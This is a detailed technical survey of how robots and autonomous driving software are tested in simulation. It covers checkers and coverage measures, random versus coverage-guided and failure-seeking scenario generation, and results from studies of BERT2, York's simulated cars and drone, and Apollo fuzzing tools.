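There is no reference model to compare the robot against, so each Bristol checker tests a single rule, and any behaviour the rules don't cover passes. Someone also has to turn each rule into numbers. One requirement, drawn from a safety standard, was that the robot stay within "allowable maximum values" to avoid dangerous collisions. The group interpreted this in four ways and wrote a checker for each, applying a limit of 250 mm per second at all times, within ten centimetres of the person, in any collision, and in a collision with the person. The robot failed all four, but a slightly slower robot might have passed some and failed others.

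Time is also harder to handle with a robot arm than with a chip. A chip changes state at clock ticks, so a checker can compare values at each tick. An arm moves continuously while the checker samples its position, so the checker can miss a brief contact between samples unless the software estimates the path in between.

A real person also reacts to what the robot does. The simulated person can wait for the robot's signal, which may come late or never. But the generator fixes the simulated person's plan before the run begins, so they won't pull their hand away if they see the robot's arm swinging towards it.

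### When the simulator is wrong

Members of the group later worked with researchers in Liverpool to compare the simulator with the real robot. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) measured how often a handover succeeds when the person cooperates. The rate was almost 100% in a formal model and 80% in 100 simulated handovers. Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each with BERT2, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

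Much of the gap came from the gripper. The simulated robot dropped the object in 20% of runs, compared with 3 of 100 real trials, because the simulator used placeholder values for properties such as weight and friction. The simulator was also set up to have people pull harder than some of the volunteers did. After the researchers corrected both errors, 500 simulated handovers gave 87.8%. The match is less impressive because they had tuned the simulator to the same 100 real handovers.

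The trials with volunteers also exposed a weakness in the checker. One rule required the robot to give the object to a person who was ready. The robot followed this rule in all 446 simulated runs that tested it, but broke it in 10 of 98 with volunteers. The checker relied on the robot's sensors to determine whether the person was ready, so it could not detect a sensor error.

Coverage also suffered, because the robot and the person never came within ten centimetres of each other in 500 simulated runs. This left the speed rule for close contact untested, although they did come that close in at least 90 of the real handovers. More runs of the same simulated behaviour would probably not have filled the gap. They would also have taken 69 seconds each, so the 300,000 tests in the earlier calculation would occupy one computer for eight months.

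### Were the failures unexpected?

Araiza-Illan and colleagues argue that random generation can construct scenarios the engineer has not foreseen. In their first example, the person activated the robot so late in two of every 100 random tests that the simulation ended before a checker could produce a result. This happened in none of the model-based tests. The example is modest because the discovery concerned the test set-up, and the researchers could respond by lengthening the runs, changing the checker or ignoring such cases.

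Most of the other failures broke requirements the team had already written down. The excessive speed appeared in every test, so a single hand-written test with the same checker would have found it. The group then added a speed limit, and the robot kept to it in all 168 tests of the table task reported in Araiza-Illan and colleagues. The high-speed collision with the person was more surprising, but the 200 random tests missed it. It appeared in one of the four model-based tests, which the researchers had written to check other rules.

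The gripper closing near a person's hand is the best evidence for random testing. The team had foreseen this harm and written a checker for it, but the program could not track the hand and stop the gripper. Random actions showed how often this limitation could matter once a person stops following the procedure.

The large number of runs also helped. In one of Webster and colleagues' 500 simulated runs, the control program crashed because it could not connect to the software that plans the arm's movements and had no code to handle that error. At that rate, 100 runs would have had only an 18% chance of showing the crash. The crash broke a stated rule that the robot must always reach a decision, but in a way nobody had considered. It may never happen on the real robot, where the load on the computer is different.

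Two cases went beyond the stated requirements, which made them harder to catch. Hollander (2025), in *spec bugs*, calls such gaps in the requirements "perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy". One of the two cases was the dropped object. The original checker for successful handovers started only once the sensors had given positive readings, so it could overlook an object that fell earlier. Random variation may have helped to produce the drops, but the researchers had to notice the problem themselves, by watching early simulations. They then wrote a checker for it.

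The other case comes from the second robot that Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested, a wheeled assistant that fetches food and clears the table in a flat where a small dog lives. Its program is supposed to stop it when anything comes within 20 centimetres. In simulation it sometimes hit the dog anyway, fell over and could not get up. Each of the three test-generation methods produced such failures within its 50 tests. None of the four requirements for this robot mentioned the dog or falling over. The checkers flagged these runs mainly because the fallen robot did not finish its tasks, so a robot that hit the dog but stayed upright and carried on working could have passed.

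## A simulated car: does covering more situations find more faults?

The Bristol team used coverage mainly to record what its tests had reached. Researchers at the University of York tested whether a computer finds more faults when it picks test situations to fill empty coverage cells than when it draws them at random. They have tried versions of the idea on simulated cars, a robot arm and a drone. The clearest result comes from the cars, where coverage guidance made little difference.

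### Random maps on their own

Researchers at York had already found weaknesses through random generation before anyone there used a coverage measure. In *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, Arnold and Alexander (2013) made 500 maps from random noise, some like caves and others like streets or rocky desert. On each map they placed a robot that steered by smoothed nearness diagrams, an established method of avoiding obstacles, and up to five simpler robots with no obstacle avoidance. A monitoring program gave penalty points for collisions and near misses so that an engineer could start with the worst runs. The average score was 61, and the top three were 3,064, 1,574 and 988.

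The third of these is the most interesting. The steering method slows a robot down near obstacles, which is sensible beside a wall. In this run, the obstacle was another robot driving towards it. The robot could have got clear at full speed, but it slowed down and the two collided. The weakness was in the method itself, not the code, and nobody had set the generator to look for it. But 227 of the 500 runs scored under ten points, a sign that little had happened, and the ones Arnold and Alexander checked were indeed uneventful. A guide that avoided some of this wasted simulation would be useful.

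### The argument for a guide

Two years later, Alexander and colleagues argued that situation coverage could be that guide. Every random generator has biases, and a complicated one can reach some situations only through an unlikely series of draws. A program that looks for unfilled cells should reach those situations sooner. Searching for difficult situations instead would require testers to know exactly what was difficult, in which case they would already know roughly where the bugs were.

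They distinguish macro coverage, which counts what is on the map, from micro coverage, which counts what happens during the run. They favour micro coverage, as in their 60-cell example, but it is harder to achieve because the tester has to predict how a run will unfold.

Alexander and colleagues also warn that developers can become obsessed with a coverage figure and stop using their own experience. An automatic generator can easily do the bare minimum, because a situation, unlike a scenario, has no last event to mark its end, and a coverage cell doesn't specify how long or how demanding the drive should be. Aviation rules already require a strict form of code coverage, but they call the rationale for trusting it extremely flimsy. They accept code coverage only as one part of a broader safety effort and want situation coverage treated the same way. They suggest situation coverage may be most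 valuable as a check on tests produced by other means.

They also say that a coverage measure should at least lead testers to bugs that other methods would find, with about the same effort. A measure that fails to do this is worse than having none.

### Seven faults and 216 cells

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) tests whether covering more situations finds more faults. The simulated car has to find a target on a network of straight roads, T-junctions and dead ends, with parked and moving cars along the way. The simulator logs an accident if the car hits another car, leaves the road or crosses the centre line without good reason.

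The coverage model uses three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each has six levels, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. Writing a program that builds a map for a given cell is hard, so Hawkins and Alexander borrowed a simple technique from chip verification. The generator drew a map at random and checked which cell it fell in. If the cell was empty, the simulator ran the map. Otherwise, the generator discarded the map and drew another. It drew 20,000 maps this way.

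The simulated car drove each map that was kept seven times, each time with a different seeded fault in its software. Two of the faults misplaced the points the car steers towards, three weakened its view of the road markings, and two affected overtaking. For comparison, a second generator drew maps in the same way but ran every one, stopping once it had used the same amount of computing time. Hawkins and Alexander repeated the comparison five times, and the table gives the averages.

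| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled, out of 216 | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Seeded faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Maps that exposed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults exposed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The guide clearly improved coverage. Some of the random generator's shortfall was bound to happen, because random draws repeat themselves. If all 216 cells were equally likely, 218 maps would leave any given cell empty with probability (215/216)^218, or about 0.364. The expected number of filled cells would then be

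216 × (1 − 0.364) ≈ 137

The random generator filled only 78 cells, roughly as many as 218 maps would fill if each were equally likely to land in any of just 84 cells. Its maps therefore clustered, and they tended to be small, with short journeys. The guided generator reached cells outside the cluster by discarding more than 99% of the maps it drew. About 46 cells were still empty after 20,000 maps, though some of those combinations of distances may be impossible.

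The guided method more than doubled coverage but exposed only 12% more faults per map. It also ran fewer maps in the same time because its journeys were longer. Multiplying maps by faults per map gives about 860 exposures for the guided method and 980 for the random one, so a team that only wanted failures to study would have done slightly better with the random method.

In a separate series of runs, Hawkins and Alexander stopped the guided generator early, after 200 to 2,500 candidate maps, to get sets with coverage from 38% to 68%. They compared each set's coverage with the share of its runs that exposed a fault. The relationship was weak, with coverage accounting for about 17% of the variation (r² = 0.168). The share of failing runs is an imperfect measure, because it could stay flat while the failures came from a wider range of causes. Still, there was no sign in this series that higher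 coverage helped.

### Why the difference was so small

One explanation is that the faults were too easy to find. About 20% of random maps exposed all seven, so 14 random maps are enough for a 95% chance that at least one does. The random generator had 218 maps, so even a perfect guided method could not have found more faults.

Hawkins and Alexander had seeded 20 faults and picked these seven because they were easy to trigger. They had little choice, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no seeded fault, and subtler faults would have been hard to distinguish from these background failures. The simulator counted a fault as found if the faulty code had run and an accident had occurred, whatever the real cause, so even a harmless fault would have a 98% chance of being "found" at least once in ten runs. Hawkins and Alexander plausibly expect coverage to do better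 on more mature software, where nearly every accident would come from the seeded fault, but their experiment can't show this.

The choice of dimensions probably mattered too. Hawkins and Alexander chose the three distances mostly because they were easy to implement, and they acknowledge that very different maps can fall in the same cell. The distances don't measure how the other cars drive or how many junctions are on the route, so there was little reason to expect all the maps in one cell to give the same result.

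One of the distances, from the start to the target, does seem to have had an effect, because the car is more likely to have to overtake on a longer drive. The guided method's lead was 16 percentage points on each of the two overtaking faults and only 3 to 6 points on the others, and those two faults account for more than half of its total advantage. Simply requiring longer journeys might have achieved much the same result without a coverage model.

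The faults also don't fit the argument for situation coverage, which was about situations the software has no plan for, such as snow on a verge. Most of the seven faults impair something the car does on every drive, such as looking for road markings, so almost any map can expose them. A fairer trial would remove the car's response to some rare situation and see which method found the gap, much as IBM once left a block out of its processor model. A more basic limit is that somebody has to think of each seeded fault. Seeded faults can show how well a method finds known kinds of mistake, but the result may not carry over to hazards nobody has imagined.

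### A road junction with a camera

*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) moved the experiment to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic graphics. The simulated car approaches a T-junction while another car crosses its path. There are 12 combinations of routes, plus eight conditions such as fog, rain and road friction, each divided into six bands. A neural network detects the other car in images from a dashboard camera. The simulated car brakes if the network's confidence is high enough, the detected car is near enough to the centre of the image, and it fills enough of the image to be close. Each seeded fault made one of these three requirements too strict.

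The full model has about 20 million combinations, far too many to test. The generator therefore counted how often it had used each value, such as heavy fog, and was more likely to choose the values it had used least. This spreads the tests evenly over individual values but does little to ensure that particular combinations occur. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in a collision.

| Seeded fault | Random | Coverage-guided |
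|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Network must be almost certain | 69 | 58 |
| Other car must be near the exact centre | 54 | 51 |
| Other car must be extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing did better on all three faults, though chance alone would produce a gap as large as the biggest one about one time in ten. Tahir and Alexander conclude that the two methods are about equally good at exposing faults. Their case for coverage is that an even spread of tests gives more reliable failure rates for each situation. They attribute the 100% failure rates on some routes in the random runs to the uneven spread of tests. Reliable rates help an engineer decide what to fix. For instance, Tahir and Alexander could see that failures increased with standing water but not with lower road friction, which suggested that the camera was at fault, not the tyres. However, 100 runs over 12 routes is only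 about eight runs each, and two collisions in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 3% and 65%.

Perhaps these faults were also too crude. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with milder versions, chosen because they expected coverage to beat random testing on them. For example, the network normally had to be 70% confident before the car would brake. Tahir's fault raised that threshold to 95%, while the milder version raised it only to 80%. Random testing still exposed more failures overall.

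The comparison is hard to interpret because the guided runs produced 27 failures with the milder distance fault, fewer than with no fault at all. This fault makes the car wait until the other car is closer before braking, which is unlikely to make it safer. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may explain the result, but variation between batches of runs may also have been as large as the effect they were trying to measure. The two CARLA studies are therefore good evidence against a large advantage for this kind of coverage, but only weak evidence that random testing is better.

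A York experiment with an industrial robot arm had the same difficulty. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, compared random testing with five searches guided by how many hazards and unsafe actions each run produced. Each method had 1,000 runs. All six triggered every safety problem on the list, and their coverage of pairs of conditions differed by less than one percentage point. The set-up was so hazardous that only one method found any run without a problem, which left the guided searches no room to improve on random testing.

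The arm experiment was more useful for checking the safety analysis it was based on. All the methods, including the random one, produced hazards that the analysis had not linked to any unsafe action. In some runs, the operator collided with an arm that was standing still. The analysis did not include these collisions because it covered the arm's actions but not the operator's movements.

### Evidence from ordinary software

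Researchers have much more data on code coverage in ordinary programs. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. To measure how well each set found faults, they used a tool that inserts thousands of small defects, called mutants, by reversing a condition or deleting a call. A set catches a mutant if at least one of its tests fails.

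Test sets with higher coverage usually caught more mutants, but largely because they contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of equal size, the correlation dropped to between low and moderate. On their scale, 1 means that coverage and fault finding rank the sets in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault finding no better than counting the lines that ran.

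The result depends partly on how one scores the tests. The correlations were generally lowest when Inozemtseva and Holmes counted only the mutants in code that the tests had run, which removes the most obvious benefit of coverage, reaching more code. When they counted all the mutants, the correlation was usually moderate. Eight of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had also found some link that did not depend on the number of tests. Coverage therefore seems to carry some information about fault finding, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

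However, tests that a computer generates specifically to raise coverage can find fewer faults than random tests. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared the two on four aircraft systems, a NASA docking system and two parts of a medical infusion pump. On the aircraft systems, tests generated for three common kinds of coverage found up to 40.6% fewer faults than random sets of the same size. On the other three systems, the coverage-directed tests found at least as many faults as random ones, but often still missed more than half.

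*Moving the Goalposts*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, explains how this happens. The generator takes the shortest route to the code it has to cover, changing only a few inputs and leaving the rest at their default values. Random tests vary all the inputs and so produce more interesting behaviour. The generator also aims only to run the code. A wrong value inside the program may never affect an output, so the checker has nothing to detect. A stricter kind of coverage, which requires the effect to reach something the checker monitors, generally matched or beat random testing.

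The York car experiment avoided the problem of shortest routes because it generated its maps at random and used coverage only to choose which ones to keep. Gay and colleagues tested a similar approach, cutting a large pool of random tests down to a small set with the same coverage. These sets sometimes found up to 13.1% more faults than purely random sets of the same size. The gain is about as modest as the 12% per map at York, and both results support using coverage to choose among varied tests rather than to generate them.

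Random tests take almost no effort to generate, so if they also take few resources to run, it is hard to do better. Guiding the tests is more worthwhile when each run takes a lot of resources, or when the system has a bottleneck that only a particular sequence of inputs will get through. The Bristol robot's handover was such a bottleneck, and there the model-based tests did far better than random ones.

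### A drone in a mine

*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), later work from the York group, tests a simulated drone that surveys an underground mine. It describes each situation by five dimensions with two values each: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether an obstacle is in its path, whether its route passes near a wall, whether the lights are on, and whether a person is present. That makes 32 cells. The generator draws situations at random and the coverage grid records them, so coverage is used only to measure the testing. The checker applies two broad rules, that the drone must not collide with anything and that it must slow down near people.

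The main advance is in how Proma and colleagues chose the faults. Earlier York studies had picked them more or less ad hoc, but this one used HAZOP, a method from industrial safety in which analysts apply prompts such as "late" or "more" to each function of a system. "Late" led to a three-second delay in detecting a person, "unintended" to a false collision alarm every 20 seconds, and "more" to a drone that used too loose a test for having reached its next waypoint. All three faults led to violations that the checker caught. They did not compare their approach with testing that ignored coverage, so the study does not show whether the grid helped.

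The drone also crashed without any seeded fault. In total darkness, it used its depth camera to get around a corner but then hit a bar. The coverage model was useful here because someone had included darkness in it. Once darkness was included, random testing would have reached a dark situation almost immediately, since half of the 32 cells are dark and five random draws have a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

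In October 2026 the group reported a much larger gain from a different way of guiding the tests. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson, 2026) had introduced a way to rank situations by risk within the drone's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Experts write rules, for example that a dark and narrow tunnel is risky, and fuzzy logic turns these into a score that rises gradually instead of jumping from safe to dangerous. *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) then tested five deliberately faulty versions of the flight controller, running each one ten times under each method. Runs restricted to situations with a risk score above 0.7 exposed the fault 48 times out of 50 (96%), compared with 12 out of 50 (24%) for random situations. Random testing found four of the five faults at least once but never found the fifth,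 a combination of two errors that all ten risk-guided runs exposed.

This concentrates the tests where failures are more likely, just as a constraint that makes every run snowy does. The size of the gain is uncertain because Proma reports no runs of the unmodified drone in the same high-risk situations. The 2025 drone had crashed in the dark with nothing wrong with its software, so some of the 48 detections may have been crashes that would have happened anyway.

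Risk scores are also a poor guide to hazards that nobody expects. If a fault appears only in a wide, well-lit tunnel that the experts consider safe, this method will miss it. In 2023, Proma and Alexander raised a related objection to the robot-arm study, writing that it is hard to argue that testing was thorough when the search covered only places where testers expected trouble. Using some of the computing time for unguided runs would at least keep the supposedly safe tunnels in the test.

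## Driving software in simulation: random, coverage-guided and failure-seeking tests

The York cars ran simple software with seeded faults, whereas Apollo and Autoware are complete driving systems with faults of their own. The Chinese company Baidu publishes Apollo. Autoware began in 2015, and car makers and universities in several countries use it. Both systems are open source, so researchers can connect them to a driving simulator and look for ways to make them crash.

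In each system, perception software finds other road users in camera and laser-scanner data, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. In *DriveFuzz*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) argue for testing the whole system together, because an error in one part may cause harm only through its effect on another. Placing a cyclist slightly too far away may seem a minor perception error on its own, but it may lead the planner to drive too close.

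A driving simulator allows too many scenarios to run them all. One map in CARLA, the simulator from the York junction tests, has 372 places where a vehicle can start. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of starting layouts with five surrounding vehicles at about 2.5 quadrillion, not counting differences in speed. A tester can draw scenarios at random. A novelty-guided search picks scenarios unlike those it has already run, often by filling empty coverage cells. A failure-seeking search scores how close each run came to a crash, then alters the scenarios that came closest.

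### One overtaking car

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) is an early failure-seeking tool for Apollo. It keeps the road fixed and changes only the other cars' target speeds and when they change lane. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios, recombines and alters them, and drops those with poor scores.

Take a scenario in which another car overtakes Apollo's car and pulls in ahead. The tool runs it in the simulator and calculates a safety potential

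δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far Apollo's car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with comfortable braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the overtaking car leaves 60 metres free, δ is 10.

The tool then mutates the scenario. In one copy, the overtaking car speeds up after pulling in, and δ rises to 25. In another, it slows down and leaves only 35 metres, so δ falls to −15. The algorithm drops the first copy and keeps the second. Apollo can still avoid a crash when δ is negative by braking harder or changing lane, and a system without defects should do so in time.

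When a scenario scores this badly, the tool pauses the main search and tries many close variants of the near miss, such as one with a slightly later lane change. If scores stop improving, the search is probably stuck, so the tool draws a large batch of random scenarios and restarts from those least like anything it has tried.

AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenarios that ended in a crash, while random fuzzing found one in the same search time. The 13 crashes fell into five types, all of which the tool found within 20 hours. Two of the five resembled accidents recorded by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, so someone who had studied accident reports might have anticipated them.

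### What the score measures

The safety potential suits collisions between cars in traffic, but there are other ways to drive badly. DriveFuzz, the tool that Kim, Jeon and colleagues built, uses a broader score:

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/m)

A, B and T count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. Braking counts as hard above 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity. O and U count frames in which the car turns more sharply (O) or less sharply (U) than its steering should make it turn, usually because the tyres have lost grip. The smallest distance to any other road user is m, and c sets how much that distance matters. In each cycle, the tool adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible slippery patch to the scenario, tries several variations, and carries the worst-scoring one forward. The slippery patches could cause something like the courier robot's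 skid.

DriveFuzz found 33 new bugs: 17 in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA, and three in CARLA itself. The score is meant to help find rare bugs sooner than completely random fuzzing would, but it can be misleading. When a car drives smoothly towards a pedestrian it has not detected, it makes no harsh manoeuvres, so only the distance term indicates danger.

A novelty-guided search avoids this problem because it needs no definition of danger. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, used coverage in this way at Baidu to generate varied traffic and weather. But the tester still has to define what makes two scenes different, and the York experiments showed that the results depend heavily on that choice. Code coverage can't replace this definition. Kim, Jeon and colleagues found that it soon stops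 rising whatever happens on the road, because a driving system runs the same loops many times a second.

Tests that produce danger more often can cover a narrower range of situations. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared simulated pedestrians on a straight 99-metre road. When there were only a few, those that made more of their own decisions stepped into the car's path more often than random walkers did, but their tests covered fewer situations. This was partly because each test ended as soon as a pedestrian got in the way. Even without that rule, a search that spends most of its time near crashes has less time for the rest of the road.

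*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes York's newest scenario generator, in which one language model writes scenarios and a second criticises them. After each simulation, the first model writes either close variations on a promising edge case or something new.

### The likeliest way to fail

Some of the crashes a search finds may be too far-fetched to matter. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable route to a failure. Researchers first used it on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Random simulation almost never produces a near collision, and an unrestricted search could produce many just by making both pilots fly implausibly.

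In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses what the environment does at each step, such as a pilot's turn or an error in a sensor reading. A separate model gives the probability p of each choice. In a common form of the method, the reward for a whole run is

R = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T − penalty

The penalty is zero if the run ends in a failure. Otherwise it is large and grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so a smaller penalty indicates that the program is getting closer to a failure. The logarithms sum to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one receives the highest reward.

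Suppose two road crashes are equally likely apart from a few moves. The first needs one driver to brake hard for no reason, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and adds −6.9 to the reward. The second needs ten slightly odd moves, each with a probability of 0.3. All ten happen together only about six times in a million, so they add −12.0. The program will favour the first crash, which engineers would probably also want to fix first.

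The total risk can be much larger than the risk from the most likely failure. A thousand other failures, each a tenth as likely, would together be a hundred times as likely. The probabilities also come from a model, and the method will not find a crash caused by a manoeuvre to which that model assigns zero probability.

Li and colleagues used adaptive stress testing as their second baseline. It found five crashes to AV-Fuzzer's 13, and the older methods found at most two of the five crash types even in 200 hours. The reward probably kept leading the program back to the same likely crash. The comparison is a little unfair to adaptive stress testing, because a crash count doesn't measure how likely the crashes are.

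### Apollo's planner and the imaginary wall

Most later tools report finding more violations than their predecessors. *SimADFuzz* (2024), which concentrates its mutations on the vehicles nearest the tested car, found 32 more than AV-Fuzzer and 27 more than DriveFuzz. *LawBreaker* (2022) used a more informative measure, a set of formal traffic rules with 82 possible violations. Its guided search did better than random generation on two versions of Apollo, with 420 tests per run and four repeats.

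For *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) began by reading Apollo's planning code. The planner sorts each moment into one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign, and handles each with different code. The team extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one, and could test 30 of them in their simulator. Combining these with up to 32 ways for one nearby car to behave gave 712 starting scenarios. The team then used a genetic algorithm to vary the nearby car. Of 20,635 tests, 520 ended in a collision, a stuck car or a failed mission. The team traced these failures to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

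One of the faults occurs at stop signs, where Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall across the road. Only the code for the stop-sign scene can remove the wall. In some tests, the car failed to change lanes before a junction and recalculated its route after its front had crossed the stop line. The planner then no longer classified the scene as a stop sign, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again. The checker caught this with a broad rule against standing still for too long.

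Another fault kept the car from reaching its destination lane. The planner allows a lane change only if the distance between the centres of the two lanes is less than their two half-widths plus a 30-centimetre margin. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 metres. The centres of two lanes in the test were 3.88 metres apart, 8 centimetres over the limit, so the car could not change lanes, and it gave the driver no warning.

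The team also compared SafePlanner with simpler versions of itself, running each for nine hours. Random testing found four distinct bugs, none after the third hour. The full method found ten, the last in about the seventh hour. Removing either the planned starting scenarios or the genetic algorithm cut the total by 30%, so knowledge of the planner's structure helped as much as the search for danger. The version without the genetic algorithm was still finding new bugs after the full version had stopped, so it might have caught up with more time.

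### Keeping the search from bunching up

A genetic algorithm breeds from its best scenarios, so its population can soon consist of near copies. Liang and colleagues built a tool called PtoP to prevent this. It first picks a starting layout as far as possible from those it has already used. It then adjusts the positions with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a statistical method that moves a group of points together. Each point here is one road user's starting position and heading relative to the tested car, and it moves by

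φ(xᵢ) = average over all points j of [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) τ gⱼ + β ∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

At point j, gⱼ is the direction in which danger rises fastest, as predicted by a small model that learns from earlier runs. The function k is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term therefore pulls points towards predicted danger, and the second pushes neighbours apart. The parameters τ and β set the strength of these two effects, respectively.

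The table gives the share of runs in which Apollo had a collision, crossed a solid line, ran a red light or got stuck. The columns differ only in how the starting positions were chosen. In every column, the other road users then moved in ways meant to cause trouble.

| CARLA map | Random starts | Genetic algorithm | PtoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 21.0% | 20.7% | 23.1% |
| Motorway | 15.2% | 14.4% | 18.3% |
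| Countryside | 26.1% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| City | 17.1% | 18.5% | 19.8% |

The genetic algorithm was barely better than random starts. PtoP beat random starts by two to four percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on two of the four maps. The paper's headline gain of up to 27.68% is relative, comparing PtoP's 23.06% with 18.06% for the weakest rival on one map. PtoP's failures also came from more places. On the countryside map, the road users near the car in PtoP's failing runs had started from 80% of the available points, compared with 75% for random starts and 59% for the genetic algorithm.

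### What a crash count leaves out

A dozen crashes give engineers something to fix, but they don't show how much of the scenario space the tests have explored. If 3,000 independent random runs produce no failure, the detection formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the generator's scenarios cause one. The same number of clean runs from a failure-seeking search doesn't support that estimate, because each run depends on the ones before it. The lack of failures could mean that the software is good or that the search covered only a small part of the space.

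A high failure rate is just as hard to interpret. PtoP is designed to select awkward layouts, so its 30% failure rate on the countryside map doesn't measure how often Apollo fails on rural drives in general.

Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, notes that researchers have no systematic criterion for when to stop generating scenarios. Shin suggests seeding faults in the messages between a system's parts, for example by deleting a detected car from the perception output for one second. If such a fault changes the steering or braking but causes no safety violation in any test, the tests have a gap. Shin has not yet tested this proposal in experiments.

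### Scenarios with values left open

Coverage is a more direct record of what the tests have reached, and the car industry has a language for it. The language is OpenSCENARIO DSL, published by the standards body ASAM. An engineer uses it to describe a scenario but leaves some values open. For a van that cuts in, the engineer might require a speed between 30 and 70 km/h and a gap between 5 and 40 metres, but not specify which side the van comes from. A generator draws values that satisfy these constraints, and each draw gives a different concrete test.

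The same file can define what to record. If the engineer sorts the gap into bands of 5 metres and the speed into bands of 10 km/h, then 7 gap bands, 4 speed bands and 2 sides give 7 × 4 × 2 = 56 cells. The tool can record the gap at the moment the van cuts in, so a test counts towards the gap that occurred, even if the engineer asked for a different one.

ASAM's language resembles the chip language e because it builds on an earlier language from Foretellix, a company that Yoav Hollander co-founded. Foretellix sells tools for running such scenarios and says that they uncover hazards nobody anticipated. A fair test of this vendor's claim would compare how many faults its tools and plain random testing find in the same number of runs. The language can't supply a condition, such as snow, that nobody wrote into the scenario.

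Recorded traffic can reveal situations that scenario writers left out. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) turn each traffic scene into a graph whose points are road users and whose links show who is following, beside or facing whom. They then search the graphs for 18 common patterns. Across 17,000 real scenes from six US cities and 2,050 scenes from CARLA, the patterns covered 62% of the points, so even a sensible list missed more than a third of the road users.

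A car moving out of the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. At those rates, a tester needs about 35 real scenes or about 1,000 simulated ones for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Scenes that combined following with overtaking made up 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of those from CARLA. These gaps come partly from the script that generated the simulated traffic, and a tester could change that script. The study did not run a driving system through the missing scenes, so we don't know whether they would reveal any faults.

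Combinatorial testing gives a firmer guarantee for the dimensions the tester has listed. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li and colleagues on automated driving functions, in which tests that covered every combination of three values found all the listed types of fault. Search-based and random testing also found faulty behaviour, but neither found every listed type in every experiment. This fits the earlier evidence that a few interacting factors cause most failures. A search may still be better at finding a fault that depends on the exact timing of a lane change, because it can keep adjusting a continuous value that a combinatorial plan has to divide into bands.

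### Crashes nobody could avoid

A search rewarded for causing collisions can succeed by placing pedestrians where the car has no chance of avoiding them. To prevent this, DriveFuzz requires all vehicles and pedestrians to start at least a few metres apart, and none can appear mid-run. Other vehicles stay below a set speed, for example 20 mph, and pedestrians below 6 mph. These limits rule out many unfair crashes, but also real hazards, such as a car approaching from behind at motorway speed or a child sprinting after a ball.

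Another solution is to decide after a crash whether it counts. AV-Fuzzer looks for collisions in which Apollo failed to keep its distance or give way. Franco-Vivo counts a pedestrian's step into the road only if the car still had a chance to avoid the pedestrian. Liang and colleagues count any collision between the tested car and another vehicle. In one of their examples, a cyclist suddenly merges into Apollo's lane and Apollo brakes sharply but still hits the cyclist, a crash that a careful human driver might not have avoided either.

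### The same failure many times over

A search that returns to its worst scenarios will also find the same fault repeatedly. SafePlanner's 520 failures were reduced to 156 distinct cases and, after manual analysis, to 15 causes. One cause accounted for 88 failures. Another, among the most serious, appeared only twice. Apollo detected a stopped car about 20 metres ahead and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but it hit the car because its planner prioritised a comfortable ride over braking at full strength. A random sample of 100 of the 520 failures would have had only a 35% chance of including this fault.

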